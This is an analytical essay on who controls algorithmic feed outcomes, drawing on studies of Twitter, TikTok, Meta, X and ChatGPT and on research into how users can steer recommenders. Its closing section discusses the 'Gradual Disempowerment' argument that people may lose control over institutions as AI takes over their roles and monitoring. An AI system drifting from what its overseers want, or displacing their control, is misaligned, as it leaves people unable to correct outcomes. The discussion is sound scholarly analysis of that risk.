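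Twitter's researchers found that its timeline algorithm affected an aggregate the company had not been steering. When Twitter introduced the algorithmic timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) compared this control group, nearly two million daily users, with a sample of everyone else. It measured how much the algorithm increased the number of people who saw at least one tweet from a given set of politicians. In Canada, the algorithm raised the Liberals' reach by 43% and the Conservatives' by 167%. In six of the seven countries studied, the mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left.

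However, when the study looked at politicians one at a time, it found no significant association between a politician's party and the boost they received. This can happen even when one party gains more overall, because a party's reach counts each person once, no matter how many of its politicians that person sees. Suppose each party has two politicians who reach the same 100 people, and the algorithm raises each politician's reach to 150, a gain of 50%. If one party's politicians now reach two separate groups of 150, that party's reach rises from 100 to 300, a gain of 200%. If the other party's politicians both reach the same 150 people, that party gains only 50%. A company that checked only for equal treatment of individual politicians could truthfully report that it found no difference, even though one party's messages spread much further than its rival's.

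The experiment was randomised and very large, so the difference in reach is reliable for 2020, when the researchers collected the data. They could not identify which part of the algorithm caused it.

What users engage with can also differ from what they say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked the person about each tweet. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% of the recent ones.

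When asked whether they wanted to see each tweet, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to a chronological timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological timeline by 0.18 standard deviations. Someone who saw only the average over all tweets would therefore conclude that the algorithm did better, and miss that it did worse on political tweets.

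Sorting the same tweets by people's stated preferences reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side, so that people saw a larger share of posts they already agreed with. An operator that switched its target from engagement to stated preference would have improved one average and perhaps worsened another. The study covers only about twenty tweets per person at a time, and people may report more virtuous preferences in a survey than they show when scrolling.

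### Sensitive conversations with ChatGPT

Chatbot companies face the same choice of denominators. On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often people's conversations with ChatGPT show signs of serious distress, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations*:

| | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
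| Signs of suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week. (The two figures for suicide don't match exactly in scope. The one for users counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.)

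These figures describe what users bring to the chatbot, which OpenAI hardly controls. It has more control over the replies. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about self-harm and suicide, 65% in those about psychosis and mania, and 80% in those involving emotional reliance. On a test set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new version fell short 9% of the time, compared with 23% for the previous one.

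Suppose OpenAI's update to ChatGPT cut bad replies from 10,000 a day to 3,500. That would be a large improvement, but the remaining bad replies might go to 3,500 people who each get one among many good ones, or to 70 people who each get 50 in one long night. The second possibility is plausible because OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew long. In October it reported that the new model was more than 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about suicide for hours is probably affected by the replies as a sequence, so the share of bad replies across all conversations is a poor guide for that person.

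The standards also depend on human judgement. Clinicians who rated the same replies for OpenAI agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time. That is reasonable for such difficult cases, but a different panel could have produced a noticeably different rate.

By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If the share who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent had stayed at 0.15%, the weekly number of such people would have grown by about 150,000 since October. OpenAI's October figures include the share of users who showed signs of distress and the reduction in bad replies, but not the share of distressed users who received at least one bad reply, which is the figure closest to what happened to any one of them.

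## Whether operators could decide single outcomes if they chose

Several operators have stepped in to decide particular cases, though operators usually report on millions of people at once. An override is a direct human decision that replaces the system's output for a particular user, item or account.

### Overrides that have come to light

Forbes' *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (January 2023) revealed that TikTok staff could choose a video and push it into people's feeds until it reached a certain number of views. TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral* reports from the same investigation that "heated" videos made up 1 to 2% of daily video views, and that staff used heating to attract influencers and brands. eMarketer's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isn't as algorithmically driven* (2023) reports TikTok's reply that only a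 few people could approve videos for promotion in the United States, and that these made up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds.

The two figures can both be right, because one is a share of views and the other seems to be a share of videos. If they described the same feeds, a heated video would get 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. The person who heats a video chooses the video and the number of views, but software still chooses the viewers. That person therefore controls one creator's total, which is an aggregate, but does not decide whether Ana sees the video.

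In February 2023 a Super Bowl post by Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, got about 9.1 million views, while President Biden's got nearly 29 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, Musk's deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix his engagement, and about 80 people worked on it. By the next afternoon, Twitter had exempted Musk's posts from its usual filters and from the limit on how often one account can appear in a feed, and was multiplying their scores by 1,000. Twitter estimated internally that more than 90% of his followers now saw his posts. It later lowered the factor.

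Musk called Platformer's article "bogus" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*). He claimed that six months of figures on his likes and views showed it to be false, though he acknowledged a brief bug (Engadget, 2023, *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy*). Researchers at Queensland University of Technology checked data they had collected from Twitter, which appeared to support Platformer's account (Nickels, 2023, *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach*). The boost probably happened, but the evidence for its exact size comes from Platformer's sources.

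Even multiplying a post's score by 1,000 may not get it shown to every user. The example post scored 0.127 for Ana and −0.087 for Ben under X's 2026 weights. Multiplying by 1,000 raises Ana's score to 127, which would put the post first in her feed, but lowers Ben's to −87, which would push it further down his. To show it to Ben as well, an engineer would have to set its score or position directly.

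Meta's cross-check programme instead delays decisions that the system would otherwise carry out. When Meta's systems flagged a post from an account on the cross-check list, the post stayed up until staff had looked at it. Jeff Horwitz reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021 that the list had at least 5.8 million accounts in 2020, and that most of the content it shielded was never reviewed later. In one case, a famous footballer posted intimate pictures of a woman, and 56 million people saw them. Meta's Oversight Board reported in December 2022 that reviews under the programme took more than five days on average, by which time most people who were going to see a post had probably seen it. Meta was then making about 100 million attempts to enforce its rules every day, too many to give them all the same treatment.

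The largest recent override followed a requirement from Brazil's Superior Electoral Court that platforms keep election candidates out of algorithmic recommendations. X complied on 16 August 2026 by switching on a filter that removes posts by registered candidates from the For You feed of anyone who doesn't follow them (The Brazilian Report, 2026). The posts stay on the candidates' own profiles, and followers still see them.

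The filter depended on a complete list of candidates. *Após deixar 1.442 candidatos fora de filtro, X é alvo de denúncia* (Prado, 2026) reports that X left 1,442 candidates out of the filter, and that the campaign group Sleeping Giants complained that X still recommended some candidates after correcting it. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Brazilian Electoral Court Demands X Explain Algorithmic Bias in Candidate Recommendations* (2026), instead says that more than 1,500 accounts were hidden from users, which conflicts with Prado's report. It adds that the court gave X 24 hours to explain. X then asked for the rule to be suspended, arguing that it had gaps, according to Jornal de Brasília's *X aponta lacunas em regra do TSE sobre exclusão de candidatos* (2026).

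X's published code shows where people can intervene. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system, but the filters before and after scoring remain, and staff can add to them, as they did for Brazil. Staff can also write rules about where posts appear in the feed. Mick reports that X tests some new posts by accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers by showing them to strangers at around the sixteenth place in the feed.

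But outsiders can't use the code to rule out other overrides. Mick noticed that one switch was missing from a recent release, so he could only guess whether a new rule was active. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun calls the code X released in January 2026 "redacted". *X is testing a tool* (Bell, 2026) reports that in August X published more of the code and began testing a way for users to see whether it had restricted their own posts. This helps authors, but viewers still can't find out whether a person influenced what they see.

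### Any one outcome, and all of them

These cases refute the claim that operators have no say over single outcomes. They don't show that operators have a say over all of them, because two different claims are easy to run together:

- Any one: for each individual outcome, there is something the operator could do that would settle it.
- All together: there is something the operator could do that would settle every individual outcome.

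An operator could decide any one outcome by hand but wouldn't have time to decide them all. Suppose a reviewer in the example feed needs 30 seconds to judge whether an item is right for the person about to see it. She can judge 960 items in an eight-hour day, and if her time costs $30 an hour, each judgement costs 25 cents.

| What people judge | Items a day | Reviewers needed | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
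| One item for Ana | 1 | One, for 30 seconds | $0.25 |
| Everything Ana sees | 100 | One, for 50 minutes | $25 |
| Everything the under-18s see | 5 million | About 5,200 | $1.25 million |
| Everything | 100 million | About 104,000 | $25 million |

The operator can afford the first two rows for any user. The last row costs about $9 billion a year for a service with a million users, or $25 per user per day. An operator with 1,000 reviewers could cover the complete feeds of any 9,600 users it chose, but the other 990,400 would see whatever the software picked. If the service grew tenfold, the cost in Ana's row would stay the same and the cost in the last row would also grow tenfold.

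An operator can reduce the work by judging each item once. If every item reached 1,000 people, about 104 reviewers could check all 100,000 items a day. But they would be deciding only whether a video may appear at all, and a video that is fine for most people may be wrong for someone who was assaulted last year.

Software could also do the reviewing. If a language model could judge an item for a hundredth of a cent, reviewing the whole feed would cost $10,000 a day. The operator could then afford to have every outcome judged, but no person would make those judgements. Staff would write the model's instructions, which is another way of setting a rule.

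An editor could decide every outcome by choosing 100 items in the morning and showing the same 100 to all million users, as a television channel does. This would decide 100 million views in under an hour. So the claim that an operator could decide outcomes "all together" is false only if the operator wants to keep giving each user a different feed. It could give everyone the same feed instead, but would presumably lose many of its users.

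However many staff it had, the operator couldn't give every creator a large audience, because the feed has only 100 million places a day. It could give any video a million views by putting it in every feed, but only for 100 videos a day, and each one would push out something else. Exclusion is easier because removed posts don't compete for places. X could therefore write a single filter for every candidate and every non-follower, though staff still didn't choose what filled the gaps.

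### Does an unused power count?

Nobody at the operator looked at the video of the beating before it reached Ana at 8.15 on Tuesday, but somebody could have removed it. The operator therefore had one half of regulative control, the power to bring about a different outcome. It lacked the other half, guidance control, because no process that responds to reasons concerning Ana was involved. Its position is the reverse of that of the learner in the dual-control car, who guided her turn but couldn't have gone another way.

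Frankfurt's coasting driver seems to be a counterexample because he guides his car without touching the controls, but he is watching the road. Imagine an instructor with remote controls for a million cars and enough screens to follow 9,600 of them. He could have followed any particular car. If one he wasn't following hits a wall, he might have prevented it, but it would be odd to say he was guiding that car. He did control which cars he followed.

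Shepherd's measure, how often an agent succeeds at what it intends, gives a higher score. If the operator intended to keep violent videos away from Ana, one reviewer could do it in 50 minutes a day and would rarely fail. The same is true for Ben and every other user taken separately. If the operator intended to have people do this for all million users at once, it would succeed for about 1% of them. These results are consistent because Shepherd defines control relative to an intention, but for the same reason we can infer little from Ana's high score about a feed that nobody was trying to protect.

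Staff gain control over an individual outcome once one of them looks at the case. A cross-check reviewer who reads a flagged post and leaves it up has responded to reasons about that post and could have taken it down, so she has regulative control over whether it stays. Similarly, after Ana complains, leaving her feed alone is a decision about Ana. Operators keep some control even when they don't look at individual cases, because staff decide how many reviewers to hire, which cases to send them and how users can report problems. They have regulative control over those choices, and through them over the chance that a case like Ana's gets any attention.

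Users have very unequal chances of having an operator intervene in their individual outcomes. The overrides on record concern the company's owner, brands, celebrities and candidates for office. Musk saw his own numbers fall and could summon 80 people to look into it. Staff generally notice only what they measure, and they don't label or chart ordinary users individually. Twitter's 2023 code did label some accounts as belonging to Republicans or Democrats. According to code comments quoted in Fortune (2023), engineers used these labels "purely for metrics collection", to avoid changes that hurt one group more than others.

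### What a user can steer

Users can also override the model. If Ana blocks an account, its posts will not appear in her feed, whatever the model predicts. Getting a particular item into her feed is harder. The Knight First Amendment Institute thinks "not interested" buttons are better than nothing, but that platforms should offer more explicit controls.

Sarah Dean, Sarah Rich and Benjamin Recht proposed a way to measure this power in "Recommendations and User Agency" (2020). Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, restate it. An item is *reachable* for a user if some allowed change to her own ratings would make the system recommend it. If she may change at most B ratings, her power over item k is

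max P(the system recommends k),

where the maximum runs over all the changes she could make. If a job seeker edits her profile and search history in every way the site allows and still never sees vacancies in a new field, those vacancies are unreachable for her.

Some items can be unreachable for every user. Suppose a film service gives each film two numbers, one for action and one for comedy, and gives each user two numbers for how much she likes each. It multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and recommends the film with the highest total.

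| Film | Action | Comedy | Score for a user with tastes (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2a |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2b |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8a + 0.8b |

D's score is always 40% of A's plus 40% of B's plus 20% of C's. A weighted average can't exceed its highest input, so D never comes first on its own, however the user rates items. The operator could still put D first by heating it, whatever the user does. Dean and colleagues designed their audit for models that score items in roughly this way, and they related a model's complexity to the effort users need to steer it.

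Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users steer in plain language. A user types a request such as "movies with inclement weather", and the system adds a new term to the usual weighted sum:

score = usual score + w × v,

where v is an estimate of how well the item suits this user's request, and w is a weight. Asking a language model to rate every item for every request would be far too slow. So they had one rate a large sample beforehand, using 220,000 simulated preferences, and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. A new request then needs only one quick computation.

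They first tested how far this could change a feed. They drew pairs of users from a film-ratings dataset and had a language model try to turn one user's recommendations into the other's. For pairs with very different feeds, filters for genre and decade alone closed most of the gap. Adding written requests cut the remaining gap by up to about 45% for these pairs and by about 30% for pairs with similar feeds.

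Then 19 users of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes with the filters alone and eight minutes with filters and written requests. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.4 with requests and 4.4 without, and the ease of expressing what they wanted at 6.2 and 3.2. They had already seen 5% of the films recommended with requests and 15% of those recommended without. The share they marked as interesting barely changed. The sample was small and some participants were personal contacts, so the study is better evidence that people like having such a control than of how much power it gives them.

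The researchers also set w themselves, at 0.995, which let the request dominate. Carroll and colleagues note that a platform would choose this weight, or might let users choose it. Ana's control would therefore depend on the platform, because her requests would have no effect if it set w to zero.

*Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well simulated users could steer a system by only clicking on what it offered. Language models played the users, and the researchers merged the most useful strategies into a team of 26. In one task, the team had to find as many items as possible from a target category. After 20 rounds it had found 19.6% of war films but only 6.8% of the 44 film noir titles and 6.4% of the 471 romances. The researchers think romances were hard to steer towards because they vary so much. After 200 rounds, the best result levelled off at about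 55% of the targets.

Zhou and colleagues treat the 55% as a strict upper bound on what users can reach, but it's only the most their methods reached, and a cleverer user might do better. A single real user would probably do worse, since the 55% combines what a whole team found while working on nothing else. Users had more success changing the general direction of their recommendations. When simulated users with a settled taste started clicking on the opposite, the recommendations changed little at first, then reversed after about nine rounds.

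A determined user can usually shift the averages in her own feed, such as the mix of topics, more easily than she can make a particular item appear. The operator is in a somewhat similar position with the whole population of users, and can also control totals with more certainty than any single post.

### When nobody decides

The video's creator helped determine what Ana saw, because she would have seen something else if they hadn't posted it. But the creator could only aim for reach in general, not at her. Creators adapt to what a ranking rewards, and staff can then respond to the creators, but neither group does this with Ana in mind. For example, Mick reports that X has begun labelling posts that push people to reply, and that such a post may now lose its points for predicted replies, though he couldn't confirm that X had switched on this last step.

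Her own behaviour also contributed. If she had lingered on violent videos, the model would have scored this one higher for her, though lingering on those would hardly amount to choosing to see this one. She could have muted the account if she had known about it.

A user's recommendations depend partly on other people's behaviour because the model learned from their records. Akpinar and colleagues define *stability* as the largest change in one user's recommendations that could result from altering a limited number of other people's data. If altering a few people's data could change a user's recommendations substantially, strangers have more influence over her feed than she would expect, and an organised group could exploit it.

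Chance affects the outcome mostly through timing. X's system drops posts that are too old or that the user has already seen, so if Ana had opened the app an hour later, it might have dropped the video.

The selection is best attributed to the ranking model, because no other contributor used both Ana's record and this video. In X's design, the model can't compare candidates with one another when it scores them, so each estimate depends only on the viewer and the post. The differences between Ana's feed and Ben's arise at this step. But the estimates don't produce a ranking until the operator's weights combine them, and the video would not have advanced if the threshold had been 0.8.

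If any one of these contributors had been different, Ana might have been spared. None of them was both trying to cause this outcome and able to do so reliably. It seems fair to say that together they determined the outcome but nobody controlled it, much as drivers together cause a traffic jam.

### Who gains the influence that people give up

"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people to run them and take part in them. As competitive pressure gradually leads AI to take over those roles, people's influence over institutions could weaken, including both the controls they designed and the influence that arose without design.

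Feeds fit part of this description. A newspaper editor used to choose one front page, and a model now assembles a million different ones each morning. The model's lack of desires doesn't affect the argument, because Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whether people still control outcomes.

On a rival reading, influence has shifted to the people who set the objective, and anyone who can override the model still controls the decision. The Musk case is good evidence for this. If Platformer is right, he got the result he wanted within about a day because he could fire the engineers. TikTok's staff could make a video popular, X's staff reset a weight four times in four months, and in CTRL-Rec a platform could decide how much a user's own request counts. A court also changed what X showed in Brazil.

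But they can take back only some of the decisions. An operator can decide any one outcome, a few thousand people's feeds, or the overall rate. To decide every individual outcome, it would have to give up personalisation and risk losing its users to a competitor. Kulveit and colleagues fear something close to this, a power that people still formally hold but can't use without too great a loss. The rival reading also gets weaker as models take over supervision. If one model enforces the rules, another measures how many violations remain and software tunes the weights, the people who chose the objective may not notice when the results stop matching what they wanted.

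At present the rival reading fits rates and famous accounts better, because operators who wanted those to change have changed them. For most of the 100 million daily views, the model makes the selection and no person reviews it. Part of the editor's old power over what Ana reads now belongs to a few people who could use it on her behalf but have no particular reason to. Ana has gained very little of it.
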